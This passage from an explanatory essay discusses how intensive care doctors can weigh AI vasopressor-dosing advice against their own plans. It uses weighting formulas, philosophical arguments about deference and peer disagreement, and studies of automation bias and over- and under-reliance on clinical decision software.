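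Their warning rests on argument rather than experiment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) provide some support for it in *To trust or to think*. They found that design features that make people think before accepting a program's advice can reduce over-reliance, but they did not test doctors choosing drug doses in intensive care.

A plan is more useful if it includes a reason and what would change it, because the doctor then has more than two numbers to compare. She might note "0.20, because the patient is only 5 mmHg below target and still passing urine, but higher if her lactate rises". If the tablet then shows 0.30, the doctor can check whether the lactate has risen since she last looked.

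### Checking what went into the number

Some disagreements disappear once someone corrects the data. The doctor can check the patient's weight, the current pump rate, the time of the last blood test, and whether a nurse has just changed the syringe. These checks take a minute or two and don't require knowing how the software works.

The pressure reading needs the most careful checking, because the doctor probably relied on it too. If the pressure sensor is 7 cm above the level of the patient's heart, the monitor reads about 5 mmHg too low. That would explain the whole difference between her reading of 60 and the target of 65. She might then need less noradrenaline than either the doctor or the software proposed.

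An odd-looking recommendation may not prompt doctors to make these checks. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tracked doctors' eye movements in a simulated unit and found that they looked at the monitor and chart no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. It is therefore safer to check the inputs every time the advice would change the treatment.

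### How large a gap matters

The doctors in that simulation prescribed widely different first doses for the same patient. If the tablet had recommended 0.22, the difference from 0.20 would have been too small to investigate, since a competent doctor might easily have chosen either. A gap of 0.10 deserves more attention, partly because the doctor may need to consider vasopressin. A recommendation of 2.0 would suggest a misplaced decimal point.

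A close match between the software's recommendation and the doctor's plan is less reassuring than it seems. In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand argue that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does, since a doctor and a program can both be wrong. If the sensor is too high, both may arrive at 0.20 from the same false reading. It is therefore worth checking the inputs even when the two agree.

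### Facts that only one side had

The doctor has examined the patient and may have seen cold, mottled skin or heavy sweating. She may also know that a surgeon is about to drain an abscess. The software bases its recommendation on the records of thousands of patients and dozens of measurements from this one, and it may pick up a slow change that a busy doctor has missed. Habli and colleagues point out that clinicians under pressure sometimes leave a treatment unchanged after the patient has changed, though this isn't always harmful. They also note that the AI Clinician considers only the patient's current state, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid.

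Before changing the recommended dose because of something she has seen, the doctor should ask whether the software already used that information. If she lowers the dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, and the software used the kidney results, she counts the same fact twice. Vendors should therefore supply a list of the software's inputs.

She also has to decide whether a missing fact supports a higher or a lower dose. Mottled skin might mean that the tissues need more support, or that the vessels are already too narrow and more noradrenaline would make things worse. Until she knows which is more likely, the mottling is a reason to examine the patient further, but not to go above or below 0.30.

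Pozzi and colleagues distinguish disagreements about evidence from disagreements about how much weight it deserves and what matters to the patient. In their hypothetical example, a program recommends a full course of blood-thinning drugs for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lungs and a history of bleeding, while an experienced doctor prefers close monitoring without the drugs. The doctor knows that the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, and the program may have relied mainly on the scan. If they disagree because the program lacked a fact, supplying it may settle the matter, but more data won't help if they disagree about how much bleeding risk is acceptable.

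### Combining two estimates

If both doses still look reasonable, the doctor can treat them as two imperfect measurements of the best dose. Suppose she puts a weight *w* on the advice. The combined dose is then:

(1 − w) × her dose + w × recommended dose

Let *c* be the clinician's typical error and *a* the software's. These are the usual distances between each one's dose and the best dose for patients like this (strictly, the root-mean-square errors). Let *r* be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The average squared error of the combined dose is:

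(1 − w)²c² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·c·a

The weight that makes this as small as possible is:

w = (c² − r·c·a) / (c² + a² − 2r·c·a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor's typical error is 0.08 mcg/kg/min, the software's is 0.06, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The numerator is 0.0064 − 0.0024 = 0.0040, and the denominator is 0.0064 + 0.0036 − 0.0048 = 0.0052. The weight on the software's recommendation is about 0.77, so the combined dose is 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.10, or about 0.28 mcg/kg/min.

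The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Doctor's error (c) | Software's error (a) | Correlation (r) | Weight on the advice | Combined dose | Typical error of combined dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.058 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.048 |
| 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.061 |
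| 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.058 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.080 |

Combining the doctor's plan with the software's recommendation helps most when their errors are unrelated, because the errors then partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.75, the doctor's plan gets no weight because it amounts to the software's dose plus some extra error. If the doctor uses information the software lacked, such as an examination of the patient, the correlation falls and her plan deserves more weight.

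In the last row, the pressure reading that the software used proves faulty, and the software's typical error rises to 0.16. The weight on its advice falls to 0, so the doctor keeps her planned 0.20. If the software's error were larger, the formula would give a negative weight, moving her plan away from the advice. Guessed errors don't justify that, so she should treat a negative weight as 0.

But that row assumes the doctor based her plan on a better reading, such as one from an arm cuff. If she used the same faulty reading, her error also rises to 0.16, and the formula gives a weight of 0.5 whatever the correlation (unless it is exactly 1). She would then set the pump to 0.25 based on two bad estimates. The formula can't detect a faulty reading, so she has to check the inputs before using it.

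### Why the formula is only a guide

Nobody knows how large these errors are, because measuring them would require knowing the best dose for many patients, which no one can observe. The spread of doses that different doctors choose for the same patient gives a rough idea of how much individual doctors err, but all the doses could be too high or too low.

The number a program displays can look more precise than it is. The AI Clinician's band for 0.30 runs from 0.22 to 0.45. If the best dose is equally likely to be anywhere in that band, the typical error is about 0.075 even when the program has chosen the correct band. The error of 0.06 used in the example would therefore be too low for such a program.

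The formula also assumes that neither the doctor's dose nor the software's is consistently too high or too low. The AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them, and no one has established which was right. The formula further assumes that both doses are estimates of the same thing. If the doctor chose 0.20 to bring the pressure to 65 mmHg, while the software recommended a dose associated with survival at 90 days, the average of the two doses has no clear meaning.

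The exact weight often matters little. With errors of 0.08 and 0.06 and a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two doses equally gives 0.25, with a typical error of 0.061, compared with 0.058 at the best weight. Similarly, Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that formulas combining several facts to make a prediction still predicted well with crude weights, even equal ones.

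Equal weighting fails when one source is much less accurate than the other. If the doctor's typical error is 0.08 and the software's is 0.16, averaging the two recommendations raises the doctor's error to about 0.11. Equal weighting is a reasonable starting point for a tool with good evidence behind it, but not for one tested only on old records.

### Choices that can't be averaged

A doctor can compromise between doses of 0.20 and 0.30 by giving 0.25, but she can't half start a patient on dialysis. Other choices have a middle option that is worse than either alternative. A patient whose blood pressure is low because of hidden bleeding needs blood and someone to stop the bleeding, while one whose pressure is low because of septic shock may need more noradrenaline. Giving half of each treatment could fail in either case.

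In the lung clot example, Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, a compromise between no drug and a full course. That could be the best treatment, but being in the middle is not a reason to choose it. It still carries a risk of bleeding and might not be enough if the clot is dangerous. The doctor should judge it as a third option with its own risks.

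A doctor making an either-or choice needs to compare the harm of each mistake. Suppose she is deciding whether to add vasopressin, and withholding it from a patient who needs it does three times as much harm as giving it to one who doesn't. She should give it if the chance that the patient needs it is above 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%.

Suppose she puts that chance at 20%, and the software then recommends vasopressin. How much she should change her estimate depends on how often the software recommends vasopressin to patients who don't need it.

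- If the software recommends vasopressin for 90% of patients who need it and 30% of those who don't, the chance rises from 20% to 43%. She should give it.
- If the software recommends it for 90% of those who need it and 80% of those who don't, the chance rises only to 22%. She should still wait.

The rule in the OVISS study would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients at some point. If that rate applied to patients like this one, a recommendation for vasopressin could raise a 20% chance to no more than 23% (0.20 / 0.87). She might learn more from the hour at which the rule recommends it, or from a recommendation against vasopressin, which would be rarer.

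### A step the doctor can take back

The combination formula treats a dose 0.05 too high as equally bad as one 0.05 too low. If the patient's heart rhythm is already unstable, the higher dose may be worse, and the doctor should aim below 0.28. If the patient's kidneys are failing for lack of blood, the lower dose may be worse. Trials show that both too much and too little can do harm in some settings, but they don't show how much worse one error would be than the other for this patient.

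The doctor can limit the harm from either mistake by choosing a step that she can undo. Because the body clears noradrenaline quickly, she can set the pump to 0.25, look again in 15 minutes and lower the rate if the patient's heart rhythm gets worse. She can't easily remove a litre of fluid once it is given, so a disagreement about fluid deserves more thought beforehand, and perhaps a smaller amount first, with a check before giving more.

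She should decide in advance what she will look for, because otherwise almost any result can seem to support her choice. For this patient, she might keep the dose at 0.25 if the pressure reaches 65 mmHg with a steady rhythm, and consider vasopressin if it doesn't. Most dose increases in the Utah units failed, so she should expect to decide again soon.

The reassessment can't show whether the doctor or the program was right. If the patient's pressure reaches 66 on 0.25, she has met her target, but 0.30 might still have given her a better chance of survival. The tablet may keep recommending 0.30 because the program learned from survival, not blood pressure. To raise the dose at that point, the doctor would need to believe the evidence for the program's survival claim.

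### Measuring how far a person moved

Researchers describe the effect of advice with a number called the weight of advice:

(final − initial) / (advice − initial)

How far a doctor moves toward the advice can be measured as the change in the doctor's dose divided by the gap between the original and recommended doses. If the doctor plans 0.20, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and sets the pump to 0.25, the result is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. Keeping 0.20 gives 0, and accepting 0.30 gives 1. Festor and colleagues applied this formula, which they credit to Yaniv and colleagues, to the noradrenaline doses doctors chose before and after seeing the advice.

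The weight of advice measures how much a person relied on the advice, whereas the combination formula estimates how much she should have. A weight of 0.8 is sensible when the advice is good but dangerous otherwise. Researchers could compare the measured weight with the formula's estimate to detect over-reliance or under-reliance, but only in a test where they know how accurate both the doctors and the advice are.

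The score is unstable when the advice is close to the doctor's first plan. If she starts at 0.20, sees a recommendation of 0.21 and chooses 0.22, she scores 2, though she has barely changed the dose. If the advice equals her first plan, the formula divides by zero. Averages can also mislead, because a group in which half the doctors accept the advice and half ignore it averages 0.5, even though nobody compromised. A hospital that collects these scores should also look at the individual decisions.

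### Deferring to the better statistical judge

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions about people made by clinicians, who weigh the facts informally, with predictions made by formulas, which combine the facts by fixed rules. When he published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, about 20 studies had compared the two, and the formula did at least as well in every one. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his 1996 preface, which cites an analysis of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which found the clinicians' informal judgement more accurate.

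Dawes also concluded from this research that formulas outperform clinical intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a tired doctor may not.

This history supports simply following whichever judge has the better record. Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, hold that a practitioner who meets her obligations as a judge of evidence will align her verdict with a superior AI system's. They also worry that this conflicts with patient-centred medicine.

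Meehl allowed an exception for obvious and decisive facts that a formula doesn't include. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula.

The exception is useful only if people apply it sparingly. A broken leg is easy to verify and leaves little doubt about its effect. A disconnected pressure sensor or a patient's refusal of a treatment would qualify. A general impression that the patient "looks worse than her numbers" might be right, but a doctor who treats every such impression as a broken leg is relying on informal judgement again. If the LOGIC-2 researchers judged correctly, few of the nurses' larger dose changes in that trial qualified as broken-leg exceptions.

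Meehl's evidence transfers poorly to vasopressor doses that software has learned to recommend, because the studies compared predictions. Researchers could wait and count who had been right, but nobody can check a recommended dose that way. A formula's success at predicting who will die doesn't show that it can choose the dose that would prevent the death.

It is therefore reasonable to defer to a tool that has passed a direct test. A nurse using LOGIC-Insulin has good reason to follow its advice to reach her hospital's glucose range, unless she knows of something like a stopped feed. The doctor considering 0.30 has no comparable evidence that a learned policy chooses vasopressor doses better than she does.

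### Treating the software as a disagreeing peer

On the *equal-weight view* in philosophy, two equally competent people who examine the same evidence and reach different conclusions should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. For two doctors who chose 0.20 and 0.30, this suggests a value near 0.25, or at least less confidence in both numbers. The combination formula gives the same midpoint when the two errors are equal.

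Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, apply this view to doctors but argue that software does not qualify as a peer. Two doctors can persuade each other by exchanging reasons, but a doctor's reasons can change a program's output only if they are entered as data. She could adjust the program's settings until the result looked sensible, but then she would only be confirming her own opinion. Kempt and Nagel argue that explanations of the output don't solve this, because the doctor has to supply the interpretation herself.

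Kempt and Nagel give the example of a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, even if the colleague was usually right, because someone who has died can no longer take responsibility for it.

This example supports their claim about responsibility better than their claim about evidence. The colleague's opinion is still evidence for the first doctor. If he had been right in 90 of his last 100 difficult cases, she would be unwise to ignore him just because he couldn't explain himself. A doctor also changes her mind when a thermometer reads 40°C, even though it can't give reasons.

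The doctor can therefore treat the advice as evidence, weighted by the software's past accuracy with patients like hers, without treating the software as a colleague. Kempt and Nagel are right that this accuracy doesn't relieve her of responsibility for the final dose, though legal responsibility is a separate matter.

A language model complicates their argument a little because it can respond to an objection with text that looks like a reason. If the doctor types that the patient has an irregular heartbeat, the model may lower its recommended dose, but it might also have done so for an irrelevant objection. She could test this by asking again with a fact that shouldn't affect the dose instead.

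### Calling another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a *rule of disagreement*. A physician must get a second opinion from another physician if the software's diagnosis contradicts hers, but needs to do nothing more if it agrees. The rule keeps a person answerable for every decision and uses another physician's time only when the diagnoses conflict.

Pozzi and colleagues object to extending this rule, which was written for diagnoses, to treatments. The patient with the lung clot may need prompt treatment, and waiting for a second doctor could harm her. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment. Even if the two doctors agree, they may share a mistake that the software avoided.

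A strict rule requiring a second opinion whenever the program and the doctor noticeably differ would also be impractical for drugs whose doses change all day. In a unit with 20 patients, a program that makes a recommendation for each patient every four hours produces 120 a day. If a quarter of them differ noticeably from the doctors' plans, the unit would need 30 second opinions a day. Doctors would probably start adjusting their plans to avoid the calls, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

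A narrower version is more practical. The doctor should call someone when the gap is large, she can't explain it, and the next step would be hard to undo. A recommendation to give two litres of fluid to a patient with a failing heart would justify a call if there is time to ask, but a choice between 0.20 and 0.25 for 15 minutes would not. Junior doctors may need a lower threshold, which a unit could agree on in advance.

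She will learn more from the colleague if she describes the patient and asks for a dose before mentioning the tablet's recommendation or her own plan. If she starts with "the tablet recommends 0.30 but I think 0.20", both numbers can influence the answer. If the colleague suggests 0.22 without having heard either number, that is useful support for her plan. Their errors will still be partly related because they trained in similar ways and are looking at the same monitor, so the call can't replace a check of the sensor.

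### Letting the patient's values decide

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that the best treatment depends partly on what the patient wants, whereas all of the positions so far assume that there is a best treatment to find. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments by how long patients were likely to survive, although some people would choose comfort over a longer life. She warns that if a program's values are fixed and hidden, patients could again have their treatment decided for them, this time by a computer instead of a doctor.

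McDougall wants developers to build "value-flexible" software that lets the patient's goals shape its ranking of treatments from the start. She thinks discussing the patient's wishes after the program has produced its list is not enough, because the ranking already reflects someone else's priorities. She also thinks value-flexible software could encourage doctors to ask about the patient's goals more often.

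*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits the debate between Rosalind McDougall and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. He objected that she had failed to separate evidence-based advice from the decision itself. On his view, a program can report which treatment gives the longest survival, and the patient remains free to choose another. The distinction is sound, but it protects the patient only if the screen shows what the ranking maximises. A doctor who sees "recommended: 0.30" with no mention of survival may take it as a judgement about the whole decision.

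Many patients in septic shock are too ill to discuss their treatment, so doctors have to rely on what the patients said earlier or on relatives who know them. Most patients would have no view on a dose of 0.20 versus 0.30, but they might well have one on the risk that they could lose a hand or foot from a high dose, which the AI Clinician's reward did not include. Some might accept that risk for a better chance of living, and others might not.

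The patient's values therefore belong in the plan the doctor makes before looking at the tablet. If she has refused further organ support, the doctor should not move toward it by averaging the planned and recommended doses. If she wants every chance of survival, a program that learned from survival outcomes at least targets what she cares about, and the doctor can concentrate on whether its evidence is good.

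## Following wrong advice and ignoring sound advice

A doctor over-relies on recommendation software when she follows advice she should have rejected or changed, and under-relies on it when she rejects or ignores advice that would have improved her decision. Reducing one error often increases the other, because a doctor who rejects more advice will usually reject more good advice as well as more bad.

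Over-reliance is easier to study than under-reliance, because researchers can plant a dangerous recommendation and see who accepts it. To measure under-reliance, they have to know that the advice was better than the doctor's own plan, and nobody knows that for vasopressor doses.

### A simulated ward with some dangerous advice

For a study published in 2025, Festor and colleagues built a mock intensive care room at Imperial College London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. There, 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients with sepsis, which gave 228 decisions. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and noradrenaline, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. One type of unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient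 with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

Festor and colleagues then asked doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically, as in a closed-loop system. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). These rates don't measure how often doctors would override advice shown on a tablet, because a doctor might prefer a different dose without thinking the recommended one dangerous enough to stop.

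The study's abstract gives a higher figure, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the advice. A senior colleague probably would have caught most of these errors, but the experiment recorded only the request. The abstract compares the 92% with the 29% for safe advice, which does not include requests for help. Doctors asked for help in 36% of cases after safe advice and in 40% before they saw any advice, so some of the requests had little to do with the software.

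Doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience asked for a second opinion more often than more experienced doctors (70% versus 28%). The junior doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations, but the difference could be due to chance. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade the doctor to let the recommendation go ahead. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, agreed.

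Doctors who rejected advice could still be influenced by it. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe recommendations and 0.01 after safe ones. Most of the difference probably arose because the unsafe doses were much further from what the doctors had planned. Measured as a share of that distance (the weight of advice), the influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. The invented patient's doctor might refuse an absurdly high recommendation and still raise her own dose from 0.20 to 0.28. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which is some protection.

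Several features of the experiment probably made bad advice easier to catch than it would be on a ward. The researchers invented the recommendations instead of taking them from a real program. They defined "unsafe" as extreme under- or overdosing, which they concede could overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The doctors had no time pressure and no other patients waiting, and they knew that nobody had tested the tool prospectively. A third of the recommendations were dangerous, which gave the doctors more reason to stay alert than if they had met one dangerous recommendation a month.

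### Most refusals would be mistaken

Whether the rates of 83% and 29% are as good as they look depends on how often advice is unsafe. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them unsafe, and doctors stop advice at the same rates as in the simulation.

| | Doctors stop it | Doctors let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Safe advice | 276 | 674 | 950 |
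| All advice | 318 | 682 | 1,000 |

By refusing some recommendations, the doctors reduce the share of unsafe advice from 5% of all recommendations to about 1% of those they accept. But 276 of their 318 refusals (87%) are of safe advice. Safe recommendations outnumber unsafe ones 19 to 1, so even a modest rate of wrongly refusing them leads to many wrong refusals.

If *p* is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, the share of refusals that are mistaken is:

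0.29 × (1 − p) / [0.29 × (1 − p) + 0.83 × p]

| Unsafe per 1,000 | Unsafe advice let through | Safe advice stopped | Refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 287 | 97% |
| 50 | 8 | 276 | 87% |
| 333 (as in the simulation) | 57 | 193 | 41% |

As the software improves, a larger share of doctors' refusals are mistaken. Catching more of the unsafe recommendations hardly lowers that share. If doctors caught all 50 but still refused 29% of the safe recommendations, 85% of their refusals would be mistaken. If they still caught 83% of the unsafe recommendations but refused only 5% of the safe ones, the figure would fall to 53%.

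Refusing a safe recommendation may not harm the patient, however. In the simulation, "safe" meant only that a dose was not dangerous, so the doctor's own dose may have been just as good. In the example, doctors refuse between six and seven safe recommendations for each unsafe one they stop. This is worthwhile if following an unsafe recommendation does more than seven times as much harm as refusing a safe one. The difference in harm is very likely that large for a gross overdose of noradrenaline, especially as no trial has shown that machine-learned vasopressor advice benefits patients. The same rate of refusal would be wasteful for insulin advice from a tested program, where the errors are mostly small and a nurse can correct them at the next reading.

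The two rates would also change with experience. If unsafe advice were rare, doctors would probably become less wary. Suppose they came to refuse only 10% of safe recommendations and 60% of unsafe ones. They would refuse 95 safe recommendations instead of 276, and accept 20 unsafe ones instead of 8. A hospital that logged only the number of refusals would see it fall and might conclude that staff were using the software better.

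### Errors that look reasonable

Most errors in real software are likely to be less obvious than those in the Imperial simulation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, using advice from a real program.

For each patient, the program finds the 100 most similar four-hour periods in the records of a Boston hospital. It sorts them by treatment into 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, calculates the share of patients who died in hospital after each, and recommends the treatment with the lowest share. Because the 100 cases are spread over as many as 12 treatments, some of these estimates can be based on only a few patients.

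On past records of 6,928 patients, the program's policy scored better than the doctors' treatment. But its estimated advantage disappeared for patients who had abnormal results in many organ systems, or for whom the program rated widely different treatments as plausible. Sivaraman and colleagues chose six such cases for the experiment. One was a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia who was already on noradrenaline at 0.16 mcg/kg/min and whose mean arterial pressure had fallen from 63 to 57 mmHg in four hours.

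Five sepsis experts, who did not see the program's output, rated every possible treatment for each case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The highest-rated treatments counted as optimal. Each physician then chose among 14 to 16 treatments in each of four to six cases, and saw advice in all but one case. The advice was randomly assigned to be a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

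| Advice shown | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The gap between 56.3% and 31.8% shows that doctors did not follow the single recommendation blindly, but it doesn't show that the recommendation helped them. Whether it helped depends on the comparison with the 47.1% they achieved without advice, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.077). No form of advice led to significantly different results from having no advice. The only significant difference between the formats was that doctors did better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid.

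Even that result depends somewhat on the analysis. The researchers had registered a plan to compare ratings on the full seven-point scale, but later made the share of optimal choices their main measure because it was easier to interpret. On the registered measure, the advantage of a single recommendation over options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049), and its advantage over no advice was small and uncertain (odds ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 0.89–1.67).

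Doctors relied too much on poor advice in this experiment. When they saw no advice, 8.0% of their choices matched what the program would have recommended, compared with 26.8% when they saw a single recommendation. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. In the three cases where the list of options to consider was poor, the share of doctors choosing a listed treatment rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. In the three where the list of options to avoid was poor, the share choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, even though some of those treatments were good.

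Doctors who saw a single poor recommendation still did fairly well, apparently because many of them followed it only in part. Sivaraman and colleagues call a treatment *adjacent* if it matches the advice on either fluid or vasopressors and is one step away on the other. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of doctors chose an adjacent treatment, compared with 25.5% of those without advice, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Adjacent choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further from the advice.

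In one case, a 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection, low blood pressure and faint crackles in her lungs, a possible sign of excess fluid. The share of doctors who chose to give a vasopressor only if fluid did not work was 24 percentage points higher when the screen showed a recommendation. The program can't recommend such a plan, because none of its 12 treatments is conditional. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation.

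The experiment tested decisions on written cases, with experts' opinions as the standard. The experts could be wrong, and similar training might partly explain why they agreed with the participants. About 77% of the participants worked in university-affiliated hospitals, and nearly all had at least five years of intensive care experience. The results provide little evidence about routine cases or junior doctors.

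These findings conflict with an earlier warning about direct advice. In *Just Following AI Orders* (2022), participants chose between sending medical help and sending the police to mental health emergencies. Their choices showed no racial bias without advice, but direct recommendations from a biased algorithm led both clinicians and non-experts to choose the police more often for African-American people. A critical care physician facing a hard sepsis case can use years of training to adjust a poor recommendation. Clinicians answering a short emergency scenario outside their usual work may have had less relevant experience to draw on, although neither experiment tested this explanation.

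### Accepting part of a recommendation

The adjustments in the 2026 experiment resemble what some of the same researchers had seen three years earlier. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients on screen, three of them with advice from the rebuilt AI Clinician. The researchers picked moments when the program disagreed with what most doctors had done for similar patients. The participants' responses fell into four patterns.

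| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made their own decision every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted all of it or none of it, depending on the case |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

Clinicians who ignored the advice were usually confident before they saw it, and in 3 of their 21 decisions they didn't mention it. The advice still made some of them doubt themselves. One clinician gave only fluid, but said the program had made them think more about starting vasopressors.

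Those who negotiated often took the advice on one drug but not the other. One participant initially followed a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. Another agreed with the vasopressor but wanted to try fluid for a couple of hours first. Many rejected the program's doses, including one clinician who compared its suggestion of 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

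The three participants who considered the advice followed it mainly when they were unsure. One accepted a recommendation in a case they felt ambivalent about, then rejected a noradrenaline dose of 0.25 for another patient without hesitation. One of the two who relied on the advice cited the better outcomes that the program displayed for its recommended treatment. Because the study had so few participants, all from one hospital system, the numbers in each group are a poor guide to how common each pattern is elsewhere.

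Participants chose the program's combination 42% of the time when they saw it and 33% of the time when they didn't. Agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made without advice was 50% with advice and 63% without it. Participants departed from that majority choice in 36 decisions with advice, but they chose exactly what the program recommended in only 6 of those. The differences between decisions with and without advice were not statistically significant, but the results suggest that advice can move a doctor away from the usual treatment without moving her all the way to the recommended one.

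A clinician who gives the recommended vasopressor but adds fluid and delays both by two hours has chosen a treatment that the program's estimate doesn't cover. This treatment may well be better than both the program's recommendation and the clinician's original plan, but neither the program's score nor a trial in which staff followed the advice closely would show that.

Clinicians' willingness to use advice also depends on what it covers. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports friction when the software intervened in decisions that intensive care staff saw as standard, such as giving fluid and vasopressors for low blood pressure. Staff were more receptive to advice on questions with more room for discretion, such as how much fluid to give. Some under-reliance therefore occurs because the software advises on decisions that clinicians don't need help with.

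### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software did not prompt her.

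The invented patient's doctor would make an error of commission by setting the pump to 0.30 although the patient's heart rhythm was becoming dangerous. It would be an error of omission if the patient were bleeding internally and the doctor kept adjusting noradrenaline because the tablet showed only fluid and vasopressor doses. The Imperial simulation could detect only errors of commission, since its doctors chose only those two doses.

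*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest experimental estimate of the bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

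These radiologists followed bad advice far more readily than the doctors at Imperial. One likely reason is that a wrong mammogram grade can look plausible, whereas an extreme dose of noradrenaline stands out. The Imperial doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. If this holds in intensive care, a moderately wrong vasopressor dose is a worse risk than an extreme one, because the doctor has no test to reveal the error.

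Other experiments have found much less deference. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect advice, but mostly on their own judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a more worrying result from a study of 223 healthcare professionals, which may be the same one. Incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved alone, and correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Both accounts could be true of the same doctors, because people who seldom follow advice can still do worse, on average, when the advice they see is wrong.

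In the primary care experiment, a pilot with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones on average, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. If a hospital surveys its staff about their trust in a new tool, the answers could therefore be reassuringly cautious even if staff accept much of the tool's bad advice.

Experience seems to help, but less reliably than one might hope. In the 2026 sepsis experiment, 15 participants wrote that the software could be useful for less experienced clinicians. The least experienced mammogram readers were the worst at rejecting bad suggestions, so the clinicians who could benefit most from the software may also be harmed most when its advice is wrong. Junior doctors at Imperial made up for this by asking for help, which works at night only if a senior colleague is available.

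Language models may worsen the problem, because a fluent, confident explanation can make a weak answer seem well founded. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The review of AI in psychology cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in diagnosis when the model was wrong. The trial is evidence that language models can mislead doctors, but not that they do so more than other software.

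### Alerts that staff dismiss

Hospitals have a longer record of under-reliance than of over-reliance, because their prescribing systems have issued drug warnings for years. Alert fatigue sets in when staff see so many unimportant warnings that they stop paying attention to any of them. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* (2026) explains that a more sensitive system catches more real problems but usually also raises more false alarms, so staff learn to ignore it.

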